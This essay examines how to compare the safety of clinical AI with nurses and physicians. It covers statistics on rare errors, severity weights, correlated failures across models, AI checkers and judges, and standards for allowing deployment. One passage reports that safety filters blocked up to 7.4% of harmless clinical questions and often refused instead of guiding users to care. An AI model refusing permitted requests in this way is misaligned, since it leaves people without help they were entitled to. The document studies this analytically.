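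A grader can agree closely with physicians and still raise mostly false flags when severe errors are rare. NOHARM's automatic grader agreed with physicians at least as closely as they agreed with one another, on 1,410 labels. That is good evidence for using it to score management plans, in which errors are common. But even if a grader had made no false flags in 1,410 checks, the rule of three would show only that its false-flag rate was below about 0.2%. If 1 answer in 10,000 contained a severe error, a false-flag rate of 0.2% would still make about 95% of the flags false.

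Physicians can check every flag, on the nurses' answers as well as the chatbot's. This is practical because they read only the 2,100 flagged answers rather than all 200,000. Their review removes false flags but doesn't find the severe errors that the grader missed, and those are so rare that a spot check of unflagged answers is unlikely to find them either. To estimate how many the grader misses, the evaluator can plant answers with known severe errors and count how many it flags. If it flags all of 300 realistic ones, it probably misses fewer than 1% of errors like them.

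### The same uncertainty about the nurses

Published comparisons often give a confidence interval for the AI's error rate but only a single number for the human rate. The human rate is usually the less certain of the two, because human cases cost much more to collect and studies therefore include fewer of them. For example, a study might find no severe errors in 30,000 cases handled by a chatbot and one in 2,000 cases handled by a group of nurses.

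| | Cases | Severe errors | Rate per 10,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 30,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1.2 |
| Nurses | 2,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.1 to 28 |

(The chatbot's interval ends at 1.2, not the 1.0 that the rule of three gives, because an interval with two ends uses 3.7/*n*.)

The difference between the nurses' rate of 5 severe errors per 10,000 cases and the chatbot's rate of zero rests on one mistake, and the intervals overlap. If the chatbot and the nurses were equally safe, and one error occurred somewhere in the 32,000 cases, it would fall among the nurses' 2,000 cases one time in 16. That is suggestive, but it falls short of the usual standard of one time in 20.

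A cautious comparison uses the upper end of the chatbot's interval and the lower end of the nurses' interval, 1.2 against 0.1. Winkler and colleagues warn that a high estimate of a risk can seem conservative but have the opposite effect when it is used in a further calculation. Here, an evaluator who used the upper end of both intervals would compare 1.2 with 28, and the chatbot would look more than 20 times as safe as the nurses.

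Drug researchers handle a similar problem by adding more people to the comparison. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of whether a painkiller damages the liver. If none of the 1,250 patients who received it had liver problems, the rule of three would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 of them to have liver problems regardless of the painkiller. They therefore also followed a similar number of patients who received other painkillers over the same period, and used the records of another 10,000 from an earlier period.

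Health services could do the same for nurses by pooling recorded calls from many advice lines, provided that every line looked for severe errors in the same way. The human baselines in current studies are much smaller. In NOHARM's randomized study, the physicians working without AI wrote 202 plans. If graders had found no severe errors in them, the physicians' true rate could still have been as high as 1.5%, even if all the plans were independent.

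## Weighing severity and failures that repeat across many patients

Even precise error rates for an AI system and for clinicians are not enough to determine which is safer. Twenty missed strokes do far more harm than twenty missed sprains. Two services can also do the same harm on average, while one does far more than the other in its worst year.

### Expected harm and who sets the weights

Suppose a chatbot and a nurse line each make 20 harmful errors per 10,000 contacts. (The figures in this section's worked examples are invented unless a source is named.)

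| Result of the error | Chatbot | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay | 17 | 10 |
| Permanent disability | 0 | 9 |
| Death | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 20 |

Expected harm combines these rows into one figure. The evaluator multiplies the probability *p* of each kind of error by a weight *w* for its severity, and adds the products:

expected harm = sum of *p* × *w*

With weights of 1 for a hospital stay, 10 for a disability and 30 for a death, the chatbot's expected harm is 17 + 90 = 107 per 10,000 contacts and the nurses' is 10 + 90 + 30 = 130, so the chatbot is safer. If the weight on death rises to 100, the chatbot's expected harm is 317 and the nurses' is 200, so the nurses are safer. The two are equal when the weight on death is 41.5, so the choice depends on whether a death is more than about four times as bad as a permanent disability.

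Real results can be just as ambiguous. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice questions about radiology. A radiologist had labeled the wrong options that could harm a patient as high-risk, and the worst of these as unsafe. With results from a multi-step search instead of a single search, the models' accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.1%. High-risk errors also rose, from 9.6% to 10.3% of all answers, but the unsafe ones among them fell from 1.9% to 1.6% of all answers. By these figures, the multi-step search is safer only if an unsafe answer is more than about 3.3 times as bad as any other high-risk error. The differences are small and may be due to chance.

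Researchers often choose weights for technical reasons. Wu and colleagues picked NOHARM's severity weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, and gave death no weight of its own. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) set their own weights for seven kinds of harm, from 0.25 for false or incomplete medical information to 0.05 for errors such as promoting pseudoscience. They recommend replacing these with weights from a Delphi study, in which experts answer several rounds of questionnaires.

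Asking an AI model to score severity doesn't avoid the problem. In the same study, five models scored the harm in 2,849 medical answers. One model's scores for social harm, such as stereotyping, were about twice the group's average, while another's scores for false information were less than half the average. An evaluator who relied on either model would adopt its weighting of harms without choosing it.

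Established scales help sort errors by severity. Bergamaschi and colleagues list scales from the World Health Organization and AHRQ for harm that has occurred, and the Dean and Barber scale for medication errors whose outcome is unknown. These scales don't determine how many hospital stays are as bad as one death. Clinicians know best how likely an error is to disable someone, but patients live with the disability, so they should have a say in how much it counts. Health economists already ask members of the public how many years of life they would give up to avoid a particular disability.

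People will still disagree about how to weight severity, so an evaluator should publish the number of errors in each grade and the weight at which the ranking reverses. If nobody would defend that weight, the disagreement doesn't affect the ranking.

### The price of caution

Most triage systems can miss fewer emergencies by sending more people to the hospital. Suppose a chatbot estimates each user's chance of having an emergency and sends everyone above a threshold to the emergency department. It handles 10,000 contacts, including 100 emergencies.

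| Chatbot's setting | Emergencies missed | Unnecessary referrals | Extra referrals for each further emergency caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 10 | 300 | |
| Middle | 5 | 800 | 100 |
| Cautious | 2 | 2,450 | 550 |

The cautious setting reduces expected harm only if missing one emergency is worse than 550 unnecessary hospital trips. Those trips can also lengthen the wait for seriously ill people, so over-triage needs its own weight.

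Suppose nurses miss six of the same emergencies and make 1,000 unnecessary referrals. The middle setting makes fewer of both errors than the nurses. A developer could make the chatbot look even safer by advertising the cautious setting's two misses without mentioning its 2,450 referrals, and a critic could point to the relaxed setting's ten misses.

An evaluator can prevent this by plotting the chatbot's missed emergencies against its over-triage at every threshold and marking the nurses as a point on the same chart. If the resulting curve passes below and to the left of the point, some setting of the chatbot beats the nurses on both measures. A simpler method is to compare misses at the nurses' rate of over-triage. At 1,000 unnecessary referrals, this chatbot would miss between two and five emergencies, compared with the nurses' six.

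For filters that block dangerous medical requests, the last small gain in caution can come with a large downside. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested four such filters on 1,100 high-risk queries and 1,000 harmless clinical questions.

| Filter | High-risk queries blocked | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 46.0% | 0.2% |
| Granite Guardian | 97.5% | 3.8% |
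| ShieldGemma | 98.5% | 5.3% |
| Llama Guard | 98.6% | 7.4% |

Llama Guard caught only 0.1 percentage points more of the high-risk queries than ShieldGemma, but blocked 2.1 points more of the harmless questions. The filters also often refused to answer instead of guiding the user to safe help, which can be an error of omission when the user needs care.

### The same average with a much worse bad year

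Correlated errors tend to occur together because they share a cause. They can make the worst outcomes far worse without changing expected harm.

Two hypothetical crisis chats each miss an average of 10 people in immediate danger per year. One uses many counselors whose errors are independent. The standard deviation of such a count is the square root of its average, so the yearly total typically varies by about 3 (√10 ≈ 3.2). The other uses a single AI model, which misses nobody in most years. But each year there is a 1% chance that the model has a flaw, such as not recognizing a common way of describing an overdose, that causes 1,000 misses. Its average is therefore also 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.

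Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average of the worst outcomes, here the worst 1% of years. For the model, these are exactly the years with the flaw, so the average is 1,000 misses. For the counselors, years with 19 or more misses have a probability of 0.72%, and years with 18 misses make up the other 0.28%, so the average is about 19 misses.

| | Average year | Average of the worst 5% of years | Average of the worst 1% of years |
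|---|---|---|---|
| Counselors | 10 | 17 | 19 |
| Single model | 10 | 200 | 1,000 |

The result depends on the cutoff: a 5% cutoff averages the model's one flawed year with four clean ones. The measure also gives the same value for a 1% chance of 1,000 misses and a 0.1% chance of 10,000, since both average 1,000 over the worst 1% of years.

Someone who cares only about expected harm should be indifferent between the counselors and the model. A death is just as bad for the person who dies whether or not 999 others die of the same cause. If the counselors missed 12 people a year instead of 10, choosing them over the model to avoid a disaster would mean missing two more people a year on average.

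A better reason for caution is that nobody would know the 1% precisely. If the true chance of a flaw were 3%, the model would miss an average of 30 people a year, three times as many as the counselors, yet it would have a 74% chance of going ten years without a miss. By contrast, a year of monitored conversations could give a fair estimate of the counselors' error rate.

### How independent clinicians really are

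The example makes the counselors look better than they would in practice, because real clinicians' errors are partly correlated. Clinicians learn from the same textbooks, follow the same guidelines and work the same understaffed nights. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a survey of 6,695 physicians in which burnout and fatigue were each associated with reporting a major error. They also cite evidence that clinicians give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently, which could lead a whole department to make the same mistake during a flu outbreak.

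Suppose understaffing triples the counselors' misses in one year out of ten, while the long-run average stays at 10. The worst 1% of years then average about 34 misses instead of 19, which is still far below 1,000. A faulty guideline or an error in triage software that every nurse has to use could do more damage, because a workforce that follows one script has some of the same weakness as a single model.

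The example also overstates the model's risk, because it assumes nobody notices the flaw all year. A thousand misses a year is about 19 a week. If the developer found the flaw and fixed it everywhere within a week, the model's worst 1% of years would be no worse than the counselors', and its expected misses would fall from 10 a year to about 0.2. No health service could retrain all its counselors that fast. But a quick fix depends on someone noticing the flaw, and a person whose danger the model overlooked may never report the miss. The next update could also introduce a new flaw everywhere at once.

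### Whether different models make the same errors

Using models from several companies protects a health service from shared flaws less than one might expect, because the models tend to fail on the same cases.

In the radiology test, high-risk errors were concentrated in a few questions. On the worst question, 33 of the 34 models chose a high-risk answer, and on each of the 15 worst, more than half did. Those 15 questions made up 7.5% of the test but accounted for at least a third of all high-risk errors.

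Newer commercial systems also share errors. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven of them, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, 32 real cases that mostly involved X-rays. All seven failed the same 11 cases, and on one hip X-ray they all missed the same second fracture. But doctors had picked the cases because they expected AI to fail them, and the average system passed only 21%. With pass rates that low, seven systems that failed independently would all fail about six of the 32 cases if the cases were equally hard. The other five or so shared failures are modest evidence, from a small test, that the systems tend to fail on the same cases.

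Larger studies outside medicine find the same pattern. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula that discounts many versions of one test case, their nine votes were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli estimates that panels of people provide roughly twice as many independent votes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a wider gap between models and people in forecasting. Three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation between people's errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

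Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the risk that every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on mathematics problems and found that all got the same 5.2% wrong. A standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The finding rests on only 17 problems, but it concerns the kind of event that conditional value at risk measures.

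Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, as did models from the same developer. If that continues, severe errors will become rarer, but a larger share of them will be shared by every model on the market.

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five models on 2,133 written cases. When both were wrong, two models were more likely to name the same wrong diagnosis than a model and a physician were. The best model left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% of cases, and an individual physician listed it in about 30% of those.

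That leaves about 24% of cases in which both failed, compared with about 17% if their errors were independent. Some cases are hard for everyone. The models were much weaker than current ones, so physicians may now catch fewer of the cases that models miss.

### Whether a second model catches the first one's errors

Developers often use one AI model to check another. The value of the check depends on how often both are wrong together. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two models' error rates and *r* the correlation between their errors. The probability that both are wrong is

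*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this formula to study pairs of models that judged whether statements were true. With one method of reading the models' judgments, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. These errors were common, so many would have coincided by chance anyway.

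The correlation between the models' errors matters far more when the errors are rare. Suppose each model makes a severe error in 1 case in 10,000. If the errors were independent, both models would fail together in 1 case in 100 million. With a correlation of 0.26, they fail together in about 1 case in 38,000, so the checker misses 26% of the first model's severe errors. With a correlation of 0.36, it misses 36%. Choosing a checker from a different family could prevent more severe errors than expected from the test on common errors, if the correlations are similar for rare errors.

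Some clinical evidence favors combining different models. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a checker from the same family may approve errors that neither model can recognize, and in NOHARM a different model reviewed a plan better than the model that wrote it. But in the radiology test, a majority vote of three models was, on average, no better than the best of the three. Without reference material, all three chose the same wrong answer to 5.9% of the questions.

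Adding a different kind of check may help more than adding another model. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted 416 faults in records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks. A majority vote of AI judges caught 87% of the faults, and rule-based software caught 71%. Together they caught 97%, close to the 96% expected if their misses were independent (1 − 0.13 × 0.29).

Omissions are harder to catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) removed facts from clinical notes and asked AI judges to find the gaps. The best methods caught 25% to 37% of the omissions. In an earlier study, physicians who checked notes without seeing the source document caught about a quarter to a third, so human review is not an obvious remedy. AI judges may miss omissions partly because they find the relevant passage but misjudge it, a pattern that *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs'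 Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) found in 15 models.

A checker also loses its independence if it sees the first answer. Amoei and colleagues describe an analysis of 58 cases in which a model repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second, but 3% of the time when it answered first. They also cite a randomized trial in which incorrect AI advice lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the physicians had 20 hours of training about AI.

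### What to report besides the average

A human baseline of one average error rate leaves out most of what an evaluator needs for these comparisons. A fuller report would give the following for both the humans and the AI.

| | Clinicians | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Errors in each grade up to death, and the over-triage rate | The same, graded by the same people |
| Worst subgroup | The patients or shifts with the highest rate of severe errors | The same groups, plus any language or style of writing that causes more errors |
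| Spread | Error rates of the best and worst practitioners, and how many patients each sees | Error rates of different versions and setups |
| Shared failures | The worst month on record and its cause | Past flaws, how many patients each affected and how long it lasted |

The evaluator should choose the subgroups before seeing the results. If 20 subgroups each have an average of two errors, there is about a two-thirds chance that at least one will have five or more by luck alone.

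If one nurse in 100 is dangerous, she endangers about 1% of callers, but a dangerous version of a chatbot endangers everyone who uses it. A chatbot's setup can matter as much as its version. The models in the radiology test made high-risk errors in 12.0% of answers when given only the question, but in 2.6% when also given a clinician's notes supporting the correct answer. No real service could supply such notes, but the gap shows why a model's error rate means little without a description of the information it had.

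If a clinician and an AI system will check each other, the report should also include how often both fail on the same case. Amoei and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which clinicians err in 9.5% of cases, the model in 7.5%, and both in 1.5%. Independent errors would coincide in only 0.71% of cases, so the second check would catch fewer errors than the separate error rates suggest. Amoei and colleagues propose rejecting a system if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance, but proving that a system meets this limit takes a very large test. At these error rates, a clinician and a system whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

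## Whether matching the average clinician is enough

Once an evaluator has error rates for an AI system and for clinicians, a health service or regulator still has to choose the deployment bar, the level of safety the system must show before patients may use it. Matching the average clinician is too low a bar for a system that replaces staff, because a few poor clinicians can make the average much worse than the performance of most of their colleagues. It can also be too high a bar for a system that serves people who would otherwise get no help.

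### Five places to set the bar

Regulators of self-driving cars have already had to write such a bar down, so some positions have clearer advocates there than in medicine.

Supporters of parity would allow a system once it makes severe errors no more often than the average clinician. Patients would be as safe as they are today and might get answers sooner or at night. Mark Rosekind, then the chief US road safety regulator, made a related case for self-driving cars in 2016. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) reports that he warned against waiting for perfect cars when more than 35,000 people had died on American roads the year before.

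Another view is that a system only has to leave people better off than they would have been without it. The night-time crisis chat described earlier meets this bar even though it misses more people in danger than the crisis line does, because most of its users would have contacted nobody. Requiring it to match counselors would keep it out. W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor, is sympathetic to this concern about access. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he wants regulators to test medical AI as an independent tool that can work where medical expertise is scarce. But this bar drops whenever ordinary care gets worse, so a government that closed clinics would make a poor chatbot acceptable.

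The British Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2026) proposes to allow self-driving cars that are as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The department considers this a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are distracted, impaired or drunk. In medicine, the same standard would exclude clinicians who are exhausted or unfit to practice from the baseline. Its main appeal is that licensing bodies already try to hold people to it.

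Some people who answered the department's earlier call for evidence thought that standard was too low, given what the machines can do. In medicine, the best argument for requiring a clear margin above average is that the measurements are uncertain. A system that looks slightly safer than nurses in a test may be slightly more dangerous with real callers. A single flaw can also affect every user at once.

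An absolute ceiling on errors, such as the 5% under-triage limit that the American College of Surgeons has suggested for trauma patients, does not depend on human performance. Supporters can point out that humans sometimes set a terrible standard, as when crisis counselors made no effort to stop some of the suicide attempts in progress during their calls. Opponents can answer that a ceiling can keep out a system that would save lives but still fails more often than the limit allows.

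Suppose a chatbot misses 1.5% of emergencies. The average nurse on the local advice line misses 2%, and a competent nurse misses 1%. Without the chatbot, 40% of its users would have contacted nobody and the rest would have called the line, so counterfactual care misses 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 2% = 41.2%. (These figures are invented, apart from the 5% limit.)

| Bar | Most emergencies the chatbot may miss | Result at 1.5% |
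|---|---|---|
| Better than counterfactual care | 41.2% | Passes |
| Ceiling borrowed from trauma care | 5% | Passes |
| As safe as the average nurse | 2% | Passes |
| As safe as a competent nurse | 1% | Fails |
| Four times as safe as the average nurse | 0.5% | Fails |

The ceiling is loose here because these nurses miss few emergencies. A chatbot that missed 4% of emergencies would meet it, despite missing twice as many as the average nurse. A ceiling therefore can't replace a human baseline, although it can keep a bad system from being accepted just because it matches a bad baseline.

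### An average that most clinicians beat

Suppose that nine in ten clinicians miss 1% of cases and one in ten misses 11%. If 100 clinicians see 1,000 cases each, the 90 with the lower rate miss 900 cases in total and the other 10 miss 1,100.

| | Clinicians | Missed by each | Missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| Poor | 10 | 110 | 1,100 |
| All | 100 | 20 on average | 2,000 |

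The clinicians' mean miss rate is 2%. An AI system with the same rate matches the average clinician but performs worse than nine in ten of them.

A supporter of parity can answer that this doesn't matter to someone who rings an advice line and gets whoever is free, because the caller's risk is 2% with either the clinicians or the AI, and the total number of misses is the same. This is true as long as the AI replaces good and poor clinicians in proportion and the caller has no regular clinician. The risk would double for a patient whose own doctor is one of the 90.

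Whom the system replaces makes a large difference to the total.

| Change | Missed per 100,000 cases |
|---|---|
| None | 2,000 |
| AI replaces everyone | 2,000 |
| AI replaces the ten poor clinicians | 1,100 |
| AI replaces the 90 good clinicians | 2,900 |
| The ten poor clinicians improve to the level of the others | 1,000 |

Replacing every clinician with an AI system that matches their average would not make care safer, and it would give up the chance to halve the misses by retraining or removing ten people. A health service could more easily justify an AI system that missed 1%, as a competent clinician does in this example.

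Real differences between clinicians can be just as large, as they were on England's NHS 111 line.

The competent-clinician standard is hard to apply because evaluators must decide who counts as competent. They can't just exclude everyone who made a severe error. If severe errors occur in 1 call in 10,000 and each nurse takes 5,000 calls a year, about 39% of equally good nurses will make at least one that year. Excluding them would penalize bad luck and leave a group with a perfect record, which no AI system could match.

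Competence therefore needs a definition that doesn't depend on the errors being counted. Under the Department for Transport's draft principles, for example, comparisons with human drivers should use data that sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey the rules. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter definition for automated lane keeping, under which a careful and competent driver is skilled enough to enter the training program for driving examiners. A medical equivalent might be nurses who are qualified to train other nurses, tested when rested and using their usual software.

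### The argument that waiting costs lives

The best-known argument against a high bar comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves at RAND. They modeled US road deaths under policies that let self-driving cars onto the market at different levels of safety.

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
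| Time until they drive 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The early cars save about 520,000 more lives, even though they start out barely better than people. The two researchers examined 500 scenarios. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, they found that allowing cars that were 10% better saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% better. This was true in nearly all conditions in the short term, and in every combination of conditions they explored in the long term.

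Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that users supply assumptions about how fast the cars will spread and improve, and the model calculates the resulting deaths. The most important assumption is that cars learn by driving, so putting more of them on the road makes them safer sooner. Kalra also warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and said the right bar was "probably somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND discloses that her spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and states that he had no influence on the report.

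Even the most permissive policy in the study required cars to be 10% safer than the average driver. If a system only matches the average, much of the argument against waiting no longer applies. Suppose the nurses on an advice line make 200 severe errors a year. If an AI system would make 180, each year of waiting results in 20 more severe errors. If it would also make 200, waiting doesn't reduce safety, unless the system reaches people whom the nurses can't or improves faster because it is in use.

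Faster improvement is a strong argument for releasing an AI system early, but it may justify too much. Suppose the system would make 220 severe errors a year at first, compared with the nurses' 200. Its developer could reduce that to 20 after three years of use, or after four years without patients. Over four years, early release would lead to 3 × 220 + 20 = 680 severe errors, while keeping the nurses until the system is ready would lead to 4 × 200 = 800. Early release would prevent 120 severe errors, but only by giving callers a service known to be worse for three years so that later callers benefit. In medical research, doctors would need the first callers' consent for that.

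The claim that a system has to be in use to get better is weaker in medicine than in driving. A crash is obvious, so developers can learn from it, but if a chatbot tells someone to sleep off a heart attack, its developers may never find out that it was wrong. Clinical AI also improves without being used on patients. Much of the progress of Microsoft's diagnostic system came from stronger underlying models, which would have arrived whether or not any hospital used the system.

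Chatbots can also spread faster than self-driving cars. In RAND's early scenario, the cars are nearly perfect by 2035 but don't drive 80% of miles until 2060, so few people ride in the versions that are only slightly safer than human drivers. A chatbot can reach millions of people in its first week, so its safety at release matters far more.

On the other hand, people without a car can often get a lift or take a bus, while many sick people get no medical advice at all. For them, the benefit of having the AI instead of nothing could be much larger than the benefit of replacing an average driver with a self-driving car. The case for early release is therefore strong where an AI system provides help that people lack, but weak where it replaces staff who do the job about as well. The delay is also likely to be shorter, since a developer of clinical AI might need only months to collect better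 evidence, whereas RAND compared release dates 20 years apart.

### Other objections to parity

Scale alone doesn't raise any one person's risk, though some critics object to parity because an AI system's mistakes can affect a whole country rather than one nurse's callers. At a given error rate, a million contacts produce the same expected number of severe errors whether one system or 200 nurses handle them. But errors that share a cause can affect many people at once, and a free service that never closes may attract far more contacts. If contacts rise tenfold at the same error rate, severe errors rise tenfold too. Whether that is bad depends on what the extra users would have done otherwise, which parity with nurses doesn't show.

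Another objection concerns accountability. A patient can sue a negligent nurse, and the nurse's regulator can stop her from working. With an AI system, the developer, the hospital and the supervising doctor may each blame the others. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, points out that medical negligence claims already tend to fail for lack of evidence, because patients know much less than doctors about how a decision was made. An AI system whose reasoning nobody can follow could make this worse. She answers that courts can draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep or disclose information it controlled.

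That answer addresses compensation but not the error rate. A legislature can make developers liable without changing how safe a system has to be, and a chat log is often better evidence than a caller's memory of a phone conversation. But accountability also affects future errors, because the threat of punishment gives people a reason to be careful. Goodman and Morgan (2026) argue in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that companies may have little incentive to build more cautious AI unless regulators push them. If so, an AI system that matches clinicians today could fall behind them after its developer stops working to make it safer.

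AI systems also make errors that no competent human would make. ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, for example, disappeared when a case included normal test results. Price describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia well in the hospital where it was developed but failed in others, because it had learned features of the building's environment rather than signs of disease.

The strangeness of an AI system's errors matters because it makes estimates of expected harm less reliable. It shouldn't count as a harm in itself, since a death from a bizarre error is no worse for the patient than a death from an ordinary one, and people also make errors that a machine wouldn't, such as forgetting a question at the end of a double shift. Experts who write test cases think of the mistakes that people make, so they may leave out the cases on which an AI system fails, and its measured error rate will be too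 low. A doctor or relative who might have caught a familiar mistake is also less likely to expect a strange one. Both are reasons to require a system whose errors look unfamiliar to outperform the average clinician by some margin, or to be tested on more varied cases.

Equal averages can hide harm to particular patients. Suppose nurses miss 2% of emergencies, whatever language the caller speaks. An AI system misses 1% among the 90% of callers who speak the main local language and 11% among the other 10%. The system also misses 2% overall, but theרisk to the second group is more than five times as high as it was with nurses. Berz warns that overall gains may mask systematic harm to minorities. Under the Department for Transport's draft principles, self-driving cars should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users.

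Taken literally, a rule that nobody may be worse off would block almost any change, because every new service suits some people less well. But developers can usually deploy a system for only some of its users. In the example, the service could let the AI answer the 90% and send the other callers to nurses. The overall miss rate would then be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 2% = 1.1%, lower than with either the AI or the nurses alone, and no group would be worse off.

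The most practical objection is that removing staff also removes the checks their colleagues provide. A nurse can ask the colleague at the next desk, and a physician may notice her mistake when she passes on the call. Suppose she misses 2% of emergencies but colleagues catch half of those misses in time, so only 1% of emergencies stay missed. An AI system that also misses 2%, with no one to catch its errors, would double the harm.

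Goodman and Morgan write that in autonomous services, such as Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, those safeguards are often replaced by people who monitor the system and take over difficult cases. They compare the human monitor to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student arrives at the office. The system must first identify the cases it can't handle, and they argue that AI is much worse at this than at passing medical exams.

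A fair comparison covers whole services and counts the errors that reach patients, rather than every error a nurse or a model makes. But evaluators shouldn't assume that people will reliably catch AI errors. Price argues that clinicians often lack the time and expertise to check AI recommendations and tend to trust them too much. He would give clinicians narrower duties and have experts audit random samples.

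If AI took over diagnosis, the human skill needed to catch its errors would disappear over a period of years. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau expect demand for human diagnosticians, and chances to train new ones, to shrink once machines do better. Fewer people could then notice when a system goes wrong or supply fresh data to improve it. Froomkin and his coauthors propose that the legal standard of care should require meaningful human participation, and admit that this could be expensive. The proposal also conflicts with evidence that people sometimes make a better system's answers worse. Paying some clinicians to keep practicing and to audit the AI would preserve the skill without having a human change every answer.

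### What people demand from machines

Experiments suggest that people expect machines to be safer than humans. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some judged the risk from self-driving cars and others the risk from human drivers. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be equally tolerable.

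In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan report three studies, with 4,566 participants, of why people want self-driving cars to be safer than the average human driver. They found that one reason is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it outperforms people. The other is the better-than-average effect, the common belief that one drives better than most, which makes a car of average safety seem less safe than driving oneself.

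That belief can be correct. When a small group causes most of the harm, the majority are better than the mean, as nine in ten clinicians were in the earlier example. A patient with an excellent doctor has good reason to refuse an AI system that is only average.

People have another reason to resist AI in medicine. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge found that people were less likely to use care from an automated provider and would pay less for it, mainly because they worried that a machine would overlook what was unique about them. Whether machines do this is partly a factual question, which results for different groups of patients can help answer. All three studies predate ChatGPT, and people's behavior may differ from their survey answers. For example, many people already discuss suicidal plans with ChatGPT without having been shown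 that it is four times as safe as a counselor.

The British evidence is more mixed. In six workshops commissioned by the Department for Transport, members of the public gave moderate support to the careful and competent standard. They accepted it more readily when they understood that it was stricter than average driving. They also tended to describe good driving as a set of behaviors, such as anticipating hazards, rather than as a crash rate. When an earlier government consulted on the same standard, 56% of respondents were in favor and 39% against. The department also cites a DG Cities survey in which safety wasn't a priority for many respondents, but which found that a bar above careful and competent could significantly increase support.

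Public opinion should influence the standard for one practical reason. Patients who distrust a system may ignore its advice to call an ambulance, and a scandal could end a service that was saving lives. But demanding fourfold safety also harms patients. If nurses make 200 severe errors a year and an AI system would make 100, waiting for a system that would make 50 leads to 100 additional severe errors for every year of delay. Explaining what the standard means, as the workshops did, is a less harmful way to gain support than raising it.

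### Standards in law and regulation

None of the main legal standards for clinicians, self-driving cars or medical devices is simply the average human.

#### Negligence

English courts compare a clinician with a reasonably competent practitioner of the same skill. Berz traces the test to two cases. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or restraint. The doctors were not negligent, because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted the practice. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis, so a practice without one can be negligent even if the whole profession follows it.

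Courts apply the negligence test to individual decisions, not to error rates. They consider how likely and how serious the harm would be, how burdensome the precautions were and how useful the conduct was to society. A doctor who misses a fatal illness is therefore not necessarily negligent, and a doctor with a superb record can still be negligent for one reckless decision. Even a small risk can make a decision indefensible if the possible harm is severe enough. Berz cites a 1999 case, *Marriott*, in which such a risk made a failure to refer a patient indefensible.

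Lawyers disagree about whether doctors must use AI once it outperforms them. Froomkin and colleagues predict that US malpractice law will come to require superior AI, so that hospitals relying on human diagnosis alone will fall below the standard of care. Berz argues that statistical superiority isn't enough in English law, and that doctors should have a duty to use a system only when institutions have endorsed it and it is transparent enough for them to make an informed judgment. If Froomkin and colleagues are right, a bar based on competent clinicians will keep rising, because competence will require using the AI.

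#### Self-driving cars in the United Kingdom

Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The official text still lists the section as not in force, and the principles the Department for Transport published in June 2026 are a draft.

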